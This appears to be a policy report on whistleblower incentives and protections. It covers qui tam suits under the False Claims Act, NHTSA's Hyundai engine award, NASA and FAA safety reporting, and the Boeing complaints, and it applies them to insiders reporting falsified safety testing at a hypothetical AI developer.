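*Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) compares parts of the country where federal courts have interpreted the Act differently, so that relators can expect larger rewards in some places than in others. Where expected rewards were larger, relators filed more suits. The Justice Department also investigated for longer and joined a larger share of the suits, and a larger share ended in a settlement.

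If the extra money had mainly attracted opportunists, those shares should have fallen. This is better evidence on the quality of tips than anything from the SEC programme, which publishes no outcomes for the tips it receives. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a court ruling that makes suits more valuable may also make them easier to win, and then more would settle even if the insiders' information was no better.

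In *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*, Leder-Luis (2023) examined how spending by Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, changed after successful suits over particular kinds of overbilling. Settlements worth $1.9 billion led to estimated savings of nearly $19 billion, because other providers stopped billing for the same things. The study chose successful cases, so the average suit presumably saves less. Leder-Luis could see the billing stop because Medicare keeps a record of every payment, but nobody has a comparable record of skipped AI tests.

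*Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies* (Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello, 2010) reports interviews with 26 relators whose suits had ended in settlements. All said the reward had not motivated them. They talked about integrity, public safety, justice and fear of being blamed themselves. Of the 22 insiders, 18 had first tried to fix the problem within the company.

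Half of the 26 relators reported stress-related health problems, and several described damaged marriages and careers. Their median reward was about $3 million after costs, but most considered it small for what they had been through. All 26 had won their cases, and relators who lost faced the same troubles without a reward.

Larger rewards produce more suits, although relators deny caring about money. Some relators may be giving the more flattering answer, but both findings could be correct. A larger reward makes a lawyer more willing to take the case of someone who already wants to report, and it can help a person afford to report who would not do it for the money alone.

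### The constitutional challenge

Defendants have argued for decades that the Constitution does not allow private people to sue on the government's behalf. In 2024 a federal judge in Florida agreed for the first time. Clarissa Zafirov, a doctor, had sued her employer in 2019 for allegedly misrepresenting patients' conditions to Medicare, and the Justice Department had declined to join, according to the Constitutional Accountability Center's *United States ex rel. Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates*. The judge dismissed her suit, reasoning that a relator exercises so much government power that she must be an officer of the United States, and that nobody had appointed Zafirov as the Constitution's Appointments Clause requires.

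An appeals court reversed this ruling on 1 September 2026. An officer must hold a continuing position, but a relator's role lasts for only one case, earns at most one payment and can't pass to a successor as an office does. Cleary Gottlieb's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of FCA's Qui Tam Provisions* (2026) notes that every other federal appeals court to consider the question has upheld qui tam suits.

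But the court sent the case back to the trial court to consider two other arguments, based on the clauses that give the president executive power and require the president to see that the laws are faithfully executed. The defendants can argue that a relator takes some of that power without answering to the president. The relator can reply that the department can join a suit, take it over or end it, as it did in Jackson's case.

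Similar challenges are before two other appeals courts, according to Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause*. One is Janssen's appeal, which the court has referred to mediation. The other comes from Texas, where two appeal judges have recently expressed doubts about their court's 2001 decision in favour of qui tam suits. The Justice Department has joined that case to defend the suits. In May 2026 the Supreme Court declined to take up the issue, although three of its justices wrote in 2023 that there are "substantial arguments" against the suits.

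Qui tam suits remain lawful throughout the United States in late 2026. If the Supreme Court struck them down, the government could still bring its own cases under the Act and insiders could still send it tips, but insiders would lose the right to sue for a share of the recovery. Lawyers deciding whether to spend six years on a case already have to allow for that possibility.

### When an AI developer could be liable

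A relator with evidence of deficient testing would need to prove that a false statement about the tests was material to a federal payment. The government does pay AI developers; in July 2025, the Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A developer that sells through another contractor could also be liable.

Some federal deals have been too cheap to support a large case. In August 2025 OpenAI offered ChatGPT to federal agencies for $1 each for a year, so triple damages would be only $3 per agency. A court could add penalties for each false claim, but few lawyers would take such a case for a share of the proceeds.

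Proving that the statement mattered, which the law calls materiality, would probably be the hardest part. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court called this a demanding standard and held that not every breach of a rule or contract makes a bill fraudulent. If an agency knows about a violation and keeps paying, that is strong evidence that the requirement was not material. Materiality was comparatively easy to argue in the Georgia Tech case because a contractor had to report a security score before it could win a contract.

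The developer must also have known that the statement was false, or recklessly disregarded whether it was. In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023), the Supreme Court held that this depends on what the defendant actually believed, not on whether a lawyer can later find a reasonable reading of an ambiguous rule. An email in which Tarnwick's evaluators told the release committee that its reading of the framework was wrong could therefore be very valuable evidence.

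| Tarnwick's conduct | Federal payment | Prospects under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Skips a test that its framework promises | None | None |
| Publishes a false cyberattack score | An agency buys the model to summarise documents, and the contract is silent on testing | Poor, because the score probably didn't affect payment |
| Runs a weak biology test that its staff sincerely think adequate | The contract requires a biology test | Poor, because Tarnwick didn't knowingly make a false statement |
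| Drops three successful attacks and certifies that the model is below the threshold | The contract makes the result a condition of payment | Good |

A breach of California's SB 53 would not by itself support a qui tam suit under the False Claims Act, because a false system card misleads the public and the state but does not request federal money. Tarnwick might owe California a penalty, but no relator could share it. California has its own false claims act, but it generally requires a loss of state or local money. A general promise in a federal contract to obey all applicable laws would not help much, because the relator would still have to show that this breach mattered to the agency.

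Federal agencies could extend the Act's reach without new legislation by requiring developers to certify specific test results for an identified version of a model before each payment. A false certificate would then expose the developer to triple damages and give an evaluator who knew it was false a reason to consult a lawyer about a qui tam suit.

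## Rewards for reporting vehicle defects: the Hyundai and Kia engine case

The SEC programme and the False Claims Act reward insiders for reporting that somebody has misled investors or cheated the government, while the Motor Vehicle Safety Whistleblower Act of 2015 rewards them for reporting physical danger. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American vehicle safety regulator, runs the Act's reward programme. Its one known award went to an engineer who told the agency that Hyundai was doing too little about a faulty engine.

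### Who can earn a reward

Congress wanted people in the car industry to report defects "as early as possible", according to *Senate Report 114-13*. The Act, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Whistleblower incentives and protections*, covers only employees and contractors of vehicle manufacturers, part suppliers and dealerships. It excludes investors, competitors and outside analysts, who can all earn SEC awards. The tip can be about a defect, a vehicle that fails a federal safety standard, or a company's failure to notify or report to NHTSA. The problem must be likely to cause an unreasonable risk of death or serious injury, and NHTSA must not already know about it from someone else.

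If the tip leads to a case with penalties of more than $1 million, NHTSA may pay the tipster 10% to 30% of the money the government collects. The range is the same as the SEC's, but the SEC has to pay a tipster who qualifies, while NHTSA can decide to pay nothing. Whistleblowers' lawyers asked the agency to give up this discretion, arguing that people who risk their livelihoods need to be able to count on the money. NHTSA replied in its final rule (Federal Register, 2024) that Congress had explicitly granted the discretion and that it would matter only in rare cases. California can impose a penalty of at most $1 million for one violation of SB 53, which would fall just short of the Act's threshold.

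Internal reporting matters more in NHTSA's program than in the SEC's. If a company has an internal reporting system that protects staff from retaliation, an employee who doesn't use it normally loses the award. Employees can skip this step if they reasonably believe it would lead to retaliation or the company already knows about the problem, and NHTSA can waive the requirement for good cause. A similar rule for AI would exempt many insiders who report a skipped test, because the managers who decided to skip it already know about it.

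NHTSA generally has to keep a tipster's identity confidential, but only if the tip concerns a serious enough danger. Lawyers objected that tipsters can't know in advance whether the agency will consider the danger serious enough. NHTSA answered that the Act didn't allow it to extend confidentiality to other tips, although a separate ban on retaliation also covers people who report less serious problems.

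### What Kim Gwang-ho knew and whom he told

Kim Gwang-ho joined Hyundai in South Korea in 1991 and worked on engine testing and planning. In 2015 he moved to the Quality Strategy team, which decides on recalls (Jin, 2017, *Blowing the whistle in South Korea*). That September, Hyundai recalled about half a million Sonata cars in the United States because their Theta II engines could stall.

NHTSA's *Consent Order* records Hyundai's explanation that metal debris left from machining the crankshaft could block the oil that cooled the engine's bearings, and a worn bearing could then fail while the car was moving. In the worst cases, broken parts punctured the engine block, and the leaking oil caught fire. According to a later NHTSA demand for documents, Hyundai limited the recall to cars built by 12 April 2012, stating that a factory change that month had solved the problem.

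Kim disagreed, citing a report his team had written for management. He argued that the engine's design was also at fault and that Hyundai knew the problem affected more models, including cars sold in South Korea. Fixing all of them would have been very expensive. Hyundai denied his claims and said its recalls had followed the rules. Reuters could not examine the team's report because Hyundai had sought an injunction.

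Kim first raised his concerns inside Hyundai. A meeting with the company's auditors apparently led to no action, according to The Truth About Cars' *Company Whistleblower Behind Latest Recall of 240,000 Hyundai, Kia Vehicles* (2017). In August 2016 he flew to Washington and gave NHTSA 250 pages of internal documents about the engine and nine other alleged faults. He then told South Korean regulators and journalists, and posted material online. He still received the award despite the publicity because he had gone to NHTSA first. Under the Act, information that has appeared in the news also qualifies if the tipster was the source.

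In May 2017, South Korea's transport ministry ordered Hyundai and its affiliate Kia to recall 240,000 vehicles over other defects that Kim had reported. The companies had resisted a voluntary recall. The ministry had never before forced either company to recall vehicles, according to Reuters' *Hyundai and Kia Will Recall 240,000 Vehicles After Whistleblower Complaint* (2017).

By then Hyundai had accused Kim in a Seoul court of leaking company secrets to the American regulators, as *Hyundai Engineer Squeals About Theta II Engine* describes. The company fired him in November 2016, allegedly for leaking trade secrets to the media, and sued him for breach of trust. Police raided his home in February 2017 and took documents and his hard disk. He lived on savings and loans until a South Korean government body ruled that whistleblower law protected him. Hyundai reinstated him, although it contested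 the ruling. The American ban on retaliation probably did little to protect him, because his employer, the courts and the police were all in South Korea.

### The penalties and the award

On 31 March 2017, seven months after Kim's visit, Hyundai recalled another 572,000 vehicles in the United States. Kia also recalled cars with Theta II engines. On 18 May NHTSA opened an investigation into each company to find out whether the recalls had come too late and covered too few cars. It ordered Hyundai to hand over documents and answer questions under oath.

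The investigations ended in November 2020 with settlements totalling $210 million. NHTSA alleged that the companies had recalled more than 1.6 million vehicles too late and had given it inaccurate information. Hyundai disagreed but settled. The table combines the figures in Hyundai's consent order with those that NHTSA announced for Kia.

| Part of the penalty | Hyundai | Kia | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
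| Paid to the government upfront | $54 million | $27 million | $81 million |
| To be spent by the company on safety measures | $40 million | $16 million | $56 million |
| Deferred, and payable only if the company broke the rules again | $46 million | $27 million | $73 million |
| Total | $140 million | $70 million | $210 million |

Hyundai had to spend its $40 million on a test laboratory in the United States and on better analysis of safety data. It also had to accept an outside auditor and let staff report safety problems anonymously, with a guarantee against retaliation.

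NHTSA awarded the tipster $24.3 million in November 2021. The agency doesn't name award recipients, but Kim's lawyers identified him as the recipient, according to Axios' *U.S. auto safety regulator awards over $24M to Hyundai whistleblower* (2021). NHTSA's *Whistleblower Award Determination* gave him the maximum share, 30% of the $81 million the government had collected. Kim had asked for $41.1 million, 30% of the upfront payments and the safety spending combined. NHTSA refused because the government had not received the safety money, but it promised him 30% of any safety money the companies failed to spend and had to pay to the government.

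Kim therefore received about 12% of the headline penalty. Kohn, Kohn and Colapinto, a law firm that represents whistleblowers, later argued that this approach lets NHTSA reduce an award through the way it structures a settlement. The agency replied that spending on safety helps keep a company in compliance. An AI regulator would face the same trade-off if it let Tarnwick spend part of a penalty on better testing, because the evaluator who reported the company would receive a smaller award.

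Kim spoke more openly about money than the relators whom Kesselheim and colleagues interviewed. *Hyundai Motor whistleblower receives $24 million, plans to help others speak up* (Inquirer, 2021) reports that he learned about the American law from training Hyundai provided. He said that the reward he expected "outweighed the sacrifice" he had to make in South Korea. He said this after winning the reward, but he had flown to Washington only eight months after Congress created it, when NHTSA had no rules for paying it.

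### Why NHTSA could act on the tip

A car maker must notify NHTSA within five working days after it knew, or should have known, about a safety defect. If it later learns that more vehicles may be affected, it has five working days to correct its report. An investigator can therefore compare the date on an internal document with the date of the recall. Investigators can make a similar comparison for an AI developer only where the promises in its safety framework are as precise as these deadlines.

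Kim's documents were technical, and he could explain them. He gave several interviews over the years and described how the South Korean parent company made decisions, including what the Quality Strategy team did. In its award order, NHTSA credited him with providing information it probably would not have found otherwise, and with helping it disprove Kia's explanation for not recalling cars earlier.

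The agency also had specialists who already knew the engine. NHTSA had asked Hyundai about the stalling in June 2015, more than a year before Kim arrived. Hyundai replied that it didn't consider it a safety issue, partly because a noise or a warning light usually alerted the driver. NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation was worried about engines stalling at higher speeds, and Hyundai agreed to the first recall after discussions that August. When Kim brought his 250 pages, investigators could check them against Hyundai's 2015 statements, warranty claims and the cars themselves. A state attorney general who received Tarnwick's test logs would probably need an outside expert to read them, and Tarnwick might have deleted the checkpoint.

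NHTSA called Kim's information a "primary impetus" for its investigations, so he almost certainly contributed to the penalties. It is less clear whether he got dangerous cars recalled sooner. Hyundai expanded its American recall before NHTSA opened the investigations, and attributed the decision to a growing number of customer claims. NHTSA declined to comment when Jin asked whether Kim's complaints had led to that recall. The penalties came more than four years after his visit, and the award came a year after that.

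### Nine years to write the rules

Congress gave NHTSA until June 2017, 18 months after the Act passed, to write rules for the programme. The agency proposed them in April 2023 and published the final version on 17 December 2024. It could pay awards before then, as it did to Kim, but potential tipsters had little official guidance. Two senators demanded action in March 2021, and the programme got its own web page that June, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Hyundai Whistleblower Receives First Ever Auto Safety Whistleblower Award*.

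The rules took effect on 16 January 2025. According to Foley & Lardner's *NHTSA Adopts Final Rule to Formalize its Whistleblower Program* (2025), NHTSA announced in March that it would not enforce them until 20 March so that the new administration's officials could review them. Whistleblower Network News (2025) objected that the president's order to pause new rules covered only those that had not yet taken effect.

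A year later, in March 2026, NHTSA still told visitors to its *Whistleblower Program* page that they needed no particular form to submit a tip or request an award, although the rules require anyone who wants to be paid to file one form for the tip and another for the award request.

In comments on the draft rules, Hyundai's American subsidiary asked NHTSA to make employees report internally in every case and then wait a set period before contacting the agency. It also wanted a conviction in a foreign court to disqualify a tipster. Under that rule, a conviction in South Korea over the documents could have cost Kim the $24.3 million. NHTSA rejected these requests and said that only convictions in American courts would count, because counting foreign ones might discourage whistleblowers.

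### What a single award can show

NHTSA appears to have made no second award by December 2026. It had received about 300 submissions that might count as whistleblower tips by the time it published the final rules. As at the SEC, the ratio of awards to tips doesn't measure how often tips succeed. A tip that leads a company to recall cars promptly may never result in a penalty.

There were also few awards to win, because NHTSA expected only one or two cases a year with more than $1 million in collected penalties, and in some earlier years it had none. Two of its largest penalties since Kim's award were $130 million for Volvo Group North America and $165 million for Ford, both partly for late recalls. NHTSA has announced no award for either case. Investigators may have built these cases without an insider, or a claim may still be pending, since NHTSA has set itself no deadline for decisions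 and has no separate whistleblower office.

The number of tips may be more informative than the number of awards. NHTSA received about 33 tips a year and expected about 50 once the programme became better known. American car makers, suppliers and dealers employ well over a million people, so even 50 tips a year would be fewer than one for every 20,000 workers. At that rate, AI developers with a combined 10,000 staff would produce at most one tip every two years. The comparison is crude, because many car workers never see evidence of a defect and AI staff have been unusually willing to talk to journalists. But an authority that relied on rewards alone could wait a long time for its first good tip.

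Kim's case shows that a large reward can bring a safety regulator detailed evidence from inside a foreign company, even before the regulator has written its rules, but not how often this would happen. Nobody has compared tips about vehicle defects before and after the Act the way Berger and Lee compared accounting fraud before and after Dodd-Frank, and one award is not enough to tell whether Kim was typical of the people the reward might attract.

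## Aviation: confidential incident reports and the Boeing complaints

Kim reported his employer, but most people who file safety reports in American aviation describe mistakes or hazards from their own work. A pilot who misunderstands an instruction can report it to NASA and usually avoid punishment, and NASA receives thousands of reports every month. An engineer who thinks Boeing is hiding a design flaw has to rely on a law against retaliation and a complaints office at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and both have a much poorer record. A tip about a falsified AI test would be more like the engineer's complaint than the pilot's report.

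### Reporting a mistake to NASA

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles Airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that the airline told its own pilots, but nobody had a way to tell pilots at other airlines. In response, the FAA created the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began operating in April 1976.

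The FAA funds the system and NASA runs it. According to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, the FAA recognised that people would not trust a reporting system run by the agency that punishes them. NASA can't fine a pilot or suspend a licence. The system accepts reports from anyone, including pilots, controllers, cabin crew and mechanics.

The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the rules for confidential incident reports. Each form has a strip with the reporter's name and contact details, which NASA's analysts can use if they have questions. NASA then stamps the strip with the time, returns it as a receipt and keeps no copy. The analysts also delete anything else that could identify the reporter or other parties named in the report. The FAA has promised not to ask for the reports and may not use them to punish anyone. The FAA states that NASA has never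 breached a reporter's confidentiality.

The receipt matters if the FAA learns about the mistake in some other way, such as from a controller. The agency can still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA had not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years;
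- the pilot sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

If a controller told a pilot to stop climbing at 10,000 feet and the pilot absent-mindedly continued to 10,400, she would probably qualify for a waiver of sanction if she filed a report in time. A pilot who ignored the instruction to save fuel would not. Shackelford's *Proving Inadvertence to Support an ASRP Waiver of Sanction* describes a case between these two, in which the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which hears pilots' appeals, accepted that a pilot had not acted deliberately but still refused to call the conduct inadvertent.

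NASA now usually receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has collected over 2.3 million since 1976. In February 2026, it received only 8,846. Airline and air-taxi pilots sent 4,695 of these, and mechanics sent only 260. Some reports may be copies of ones that workers first made to their employers, because companies can forward those to NASA.

Analysts publish some of the reports, without names, in a searchable database and a monthly newsletter. When they see a hazard that needs fixing, they alert an organisation that can fix it, which then decides whether to act. NASA sent 36 alerts in February, about one for every 250 reports. Staffing has limited what NASA does with the other reports. Linda Connell, then the system's director, told InvestigateWest in an old interview that reviewers looked at every report within three days but fully processed only about a fifth.

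NASA credits the reports with contributing to several safety changes, including the system that warns pilots of a possible collision and the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans unnecessary conversation during critical parts of a flight. More recently, the FAA has used the reports to study fatigue and interference from 5G phone networks. NASA is judging its own programme, and it acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents the programme has prevented. But the reports gave regulators a lot of information about hazards that they would have struggled to get through inspections.

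### Reporting a mistake at work

Many airlines also have an Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), under which employees report to a committee linked to their own company. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020) describes a committee of one manager, one employee representative (often from the union), and one FAA inspector. All three must agree on whether to accept a report and what to recommend. If they can't agree about a report of an apparent violation, the FAA inspector decides whether to accept the report.

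Once the committee accepts a report, the FAA takes no action against the employee, though they may have to do some retraining. The company can't use the report to discipline them either. An employee who reports late keeps this protection if the FAA has no other evidence of the event.

If a report suggests that a colleague also broke a rule, the committee can invite the colleague to file a report too. A colleague who declines gets no protection, and the committee refers the possible violation to the FAA. Once one crew member has reported, the others therefore have a strong reason to do the same.

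The committee can recommend changes to both the employee and the company. The company may refuse, but the programme's manager must record why and should alert the FAA to systemic problems.

The FAA keeps its totals for these programmes on an internal website and protects them from public release, so outsiders can't easily tell how many reports airline staff file. The Air Charter Safety Foundation's *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* counts 2,079 reports about 1,458 events in its programme for charter operators. When reported rule violations declined during 2025, the foundation warned that employees might be taking part less, according to AIN (2025). A drop in voluntary reports can reflect less reporting as well as safer flights.

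### Immunity as an alternative to payment

Both systems remove a penalty that would otherwise give people a reason to keep quiet. Neither pays people to report, and removing the penalty costs the government very little. A pilot earns protection by sending in a form within 10 days and knows the conditions in advance, while the SEC can pay a tipster only after it has won a case and collected the money, which often takes years.

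The FAA also gives up less than it seems to, because often only the pilot and perhaps a colleague know about a mistake, and without the report the agency would have had no case. In return it learns which charts confuse people and which runways they mix up. Some pilots surely file mainly to protect themselves, but their reports can be just as useful, and few people have a reason to report mistakes they didn't make.

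Immunity attracts only people who fear punishment for their own actions. The FAA can end a pilot's career by revoking their licence, but an AI evaluator needs no licence and may have broken no rule.

The two systems work badly when an employer falsifies something on purpose. Suppose a supervisor orders a mechanic to sign for an inspection that nobody did, and she signs. Because she signed deliberately, she doesn't qualify for the waiver that comes with a NASA report. If NASA's staff find information about a crime in her report, they have to send it to the Justice Department and the FAA with her name still on it.

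Reporting to the ASAP committee could be worse for her. The committee must exclude reports that appear to involve intentional falsification. If it excludes hers, the FAA may use everything in the report as evidence, and the company may use it to discipline her. One committee member works for the same management as the supervisor who gave the order.

If she had refused to sign and a colleague had signed instead, she would be at risk from her employer, not the FAA, so immunity would not help her. NASA could treat her report as an ordinary safety report, but it would delete the names of the parties, and the FAA could not use the report to bring a case.

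The FAA prefers to address falsification through enforcement. In September 2025 it consolidated most of the falsification bans scattered through its regulations. It explained in the Federal Register (2025) that false or incomplete records prevent it from making critical safety decisions.

### Complaints against an employer

A law from 2000 known as AIR21 forbids airlines and their contractors to retaliate against employees who report safety violations. A mechanic who is fired for reporting her employer's falsification has 90 days to complain to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Labor Department. According to the FAA's *Annual Report to Congress* (2022), OSHA investigates the alleged retaliation and the FAA separately investigates the safety problem.

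The mechanic has to prove only what Trevor Murray had to prove against UBS, because Congress reused AIR21's test in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act two years later. If she wins, she can get her job back, lost pay and compensation, but no reward. Unlike Murray, she can't move her case to a federal court if the Labor Department takes too long.

OSHA seldom rules outright for an employee under any of the retaliation laws it enforces. Settlements are more common, but a settlement may be a good result or only the best offer the employee could get, so counting rulings and settlements doesn't give a clear success rate.

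Congress did not extend similar whistleblower protection to aircraft manufacturers' employees, contractors and suppliers until December 2020. The Boeing engineers who worried about the 737 MAX before it crashed therefore had no clear protection under AIR21. In 2024 Congress let the FAA fine companies for retaliation and ordered a peer review of the agency's whistleblower office, according to Whistleblower Network News' *FAA Reauthorization Act Tweaks Airline Safety Whistleblower Protections*.

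AVweb's *Report Finds FAA Ignores Majority Of Whistleblower Complaints* summarises a Seattle Times analysis of the 728 complaints that office handled from 2020 to 2023. The FAA dismissed nearly 40% before any fact-finding. It found violations in about 8.5% of all complaints, or roughly 62 cases, which is about one in seven of those that reached fact-finding. The FAA disputes parts of the analysis and says it investigates more complaints than the newspaper claimed.

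The Spokesman-Review reports that many dismissed complaints lacked enough information to investigate or repeated earlier allegations. Both are weaknesses in a tip, but a complaint can be accurate and useful without proving that anyone broke a regulation.

A disclosure by an FAA doctor shows that an agency's verdict on a complaint can be misleading. The doctor reported that understaffing had created a huge backlog in reviews of medical certificates. Because of the delays, hundreds of people who may not have been medically fit to fly held certificates, according to *Whistleblower Disclosure Highlights FAA Medical Certification Backlogs and Airspace Safety Concerns* (2026), from the Office of Special Counsel, which handles disclosures by federal employees. The FAA concluded that the allegations were unsubstantiated, but it also increased its medical officers from 52 to 78. The Office of Special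 Counsel rejected the FAA's conclusion in May 2026, according to AVweb's *Whistleblower Prompts FAA Medical Review Changes*.

### What Boeing employees knew before the crashes

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board the two planes. Both planes were Boeing 737 MAXs with a new flight-control program, MCAS, that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle of the wing to the oncoming air. On each flight, the sensor gave false readings and MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down.

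In 2012, a test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to diagnose and respond to an unwanted MCAS activation, and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing staff noted this in six internal reports over several years but never told the FAA or the airlines, and the FAA did not require them to, according to CBS News. In 2016, an engineer asked what would happen if MCAS activated repeatedly, and another employee questioned the use of a single sensor.

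Curtis Ewbank, who worked on Boeing's flight-deck design, wanted the MAX to have a system, like the one already on the 787, that could detect false airspeed and angle readings. He told the Senate Commerce Committee that managers put cost and pilot training ahead of such improvements, and that his own manager said, "People have to die before Boeing will change things." Ewbank left Boeing in 2015, later returned, and filed a formal ethics complaint in April 2019, after both MAX crashes.

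Ewbank also described a decision that outsiders could hardly have detected. In 2014 European regulators knew of five flights on which a 737's automatic throttle had disconnected and the crew had not responded properly, and they asked Boeing whether there had been others. Ewbank said he and a colleague found five more possible cases, but their managers decided not to mention them to the regulators. If his account is right, the regulators needed an insider to get the full answer even though they had asked Boeing directly.

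Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory that built the MAX, told Congress that in June 2018 he had urged the head of the 737 programme to pause the production line because exhausted staff were making mistakes. The first crash came four months later, but the main cause of the crashes was the design of MCAS.

None of these employees appears to have reported the MCAS problem to the FAA before the Lion Air crash. They raised parts of it with managers or colleagues, and few people may have known enough to understand the whole problem. Before the second crash, current and former engineers told Gates, Miletich and colleagues at The Seattle Times that the safety analysis Boeing gave the FAA understated the power of MCAS. The reporters had already asked Boeing and the FAA to respond when the second aircraft crashed, and the newspaper published the story a week later. Whistleblowers began contacting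 the Senate Commerce Committee within weeks of the second crash.

The House Transportation Committee's investigation lasted 18 months and collected an estimated 600,000 pages of records. The *Final Committee Report*, written by the committee's Democratic staff, blamed both Boeing and the FAA. Both had suggested that the certification of the MAX complied with the rules, and the committee took this as evidence that the rules were inadequate.

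### The Senate's seven whistleblowers

The Senate Commerce Committee's *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report* (2021) names seven engineers and managers from Boeing, GE Aviation and the FAA, including Ewbank and Pierson, with their permission. Democratic staff wrote it largely from the whistleblowers' statements and documents, so much of it gives one side of a dispute, but it is an unusually detailed record of what happens to technical warnings.

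Martin Bickeboeller, a senior Boeing engineer, complained internally in 2009 that parts of the 787's wings and body did not match the approved designs. Boeing removed him from the programme before the FAA approved production in 2011. He went to the FAA in 2014, and the agency confirmed his allegations and ordered corrective action. He told the committee in January 2020 that neither Boeing nor the FAA had adequately fixed the problems, and filed another complaint in October 2021. By the end of that year Boeing had halted deliveries of the 787 because of manufacturing defects, some of them from the same suppliers. The FAA had acted on his tip but did not ensure that the problems stayed fixed.

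An FAA technical specialist warned that the 787's lithium-ion battery could cause an uncontrolled fire and wanted it enclosed in a steel box vented to the outside. According to Michael Collins, a former FAA engineer, managers overruled the specialist and left the approval to Boeing's own staff. After battery fires grounded the aircraft in 2013, the FAA required a vented steel box. The responsible people at the FAA already had the information, so a tip from someone at Boeing might have made no difference.

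Richard Kucera inspected engines for the FAA while working for GE Aviation. He identified 20 to 30 discrepancies in a new engine and says that GE then threatened to fire him for endangering its schedule. He says GE also wanted him to take charge of getting another engine through the inspections he was supposed to judge. GE denied the allegations, according to Gates's *Whistleblower report*. Boeing said in response to the Senate report that it encouraged employees to speak up and protected them from retaliation, according to FLYING's *Senate Committee's 737 Max Report Critical of FAA, Boeing*.

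An earlier Senate Commerce Committee investigation, which also began with whistleblowers, concluded that Boeing had inappropriately influenced safety tests even after a disaster. In these tests, the FAA used a simulator to measure how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure, as it decided whether the MAX could fly again. The public would have seen that the tests took place, but people in the room were much better placed to know how Boeing had affected them.

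### After the door plug

On 5 January 2024, a panel called a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Boeing had delivered the aircraft without the four bolts that should have held the panel in place. Nobody died, but the accident put Boeing's factories under intense scrutiny.

Bloomberg's *Boeing Whistleblower Tips to FAA Soar Since Door Panel Blowout* (2024) reports that the FAA received 126 whistleblower reports about Boeing from the day of the blowout through May, compared with 11 in all of 2023. That is about 25 a month, up from about one. Reports to Boeing's internal system rose by more than 500% in the first quarter from a year earlier, according to Fox Business' *Boeing's tip line submissions were up 500% on the year* (2024). Boeing had been promoting the system since the accident.

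Some employees probably already knew about problems and now thought somebody would listen, while others may have started reporting things they would once have considered trivial. The factories themselves can't have become 25 times worse in January. The low count in 2023, only 11 reports, is more worrying for a regulator. If employees knew of serious problems then, very few told the FAA before an accident drew public attention to them.

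The door workers had reason to be careful. Fortune (2024) reports that at an NTSB hearing in August 2024, the board's chair cited two of them who said Boeing had moved them after the accident to places they called "Boeing prison" and "a cage". Other employees had described pressure to build aircraft too quickly and not raise concerns. In a Boeing survey from May 2024, published by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2024), only 47% responded favourably to a statement that schedule pressure did not make their team lower its standards.

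Sam Salehpour, a Boeing quality engineer, went public in April 2024 with allegations that workers had taken shortcuts when joining sections of the 787's body. He said that Boeing moved him to the older 777 after he complained, and that he saw people there jumping on panels to make them line up. Boeing disputed this and said it was fully confident in both aircraft, according to Fortune (2024). The FAA investigated but appears to have published no conclusion about his claims, so outsiders can't tell how much of what he alleged was correct.

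A less famous case from the same month more closely resembles deficient AI testing. A Boeing employee noticed something irregular in the work where the 787's wings join its body and told a manager. The company found that several people had recorded a required test as complete without doing it. Boeing informed the FAA, which opened an investigation. The internal report got a quick response, perhaps because the managers who received it had not skipped the test themselves.

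In June 2025, the NTSB blamed the door-plug accident on Boeing's failure to give its factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight, and also criticised the FAA for ineffective supervision. In September, the FAA proposed fining Boeing about $3.1 million for hundreds of quality violations and for interfering with staff who acted on the FAA's behalf. It alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed one of them to approve a 737 MAX that did not meet standards so that Boeing could keep to its delivery schedule. Later that month, the FAA let Boeing itself resume issuing some final safety certificates for the 737 MAX and 787.

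### Boeing's delegates and AI evaluators

The FAA lets Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying Boeing's aircraft. About 1,500 of them were acting on the FAA's behalf in 2021, and the FAA office that oversaw them had 25 engineers and technical project managers, or one for every 60. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists "conflicted representation" among the five main problems the House investigators identified. The Boeing employees were supposed to represent the FAA, but Boeing paid and promoted them.

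AI evaluators who work for developers have a similar conflict of interest. They know the product better than any official, but a bad result can delay a launch their employer badly wants. When the FAA surveyed Boeing's delegates in 2021, 35% of respondents reported concerns about undue influence. The investigation included interviews with only 32 Boeing staff, so the percentage is imprecise, but pressure on even a few delegates could compromise important approvals.

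The legal arrangements are less alike.

| | Boeing's delegates | Evaluators at a large AI developer in California |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard | The FAA | Mostly the developer, in its safety framework |
| Whom evaluators represent | The FAA, for their delegated work | The developer |
| Approval before release | The FAA must certify the design | No state approval |
| Government inspection | The FAA must inspect delegated work | SB 53 contains no power of inspection |
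| If the test was wrong | A crash leaves wreckage and flight recordings | Possibly no visible harm, or harm that nobody connects to the test |

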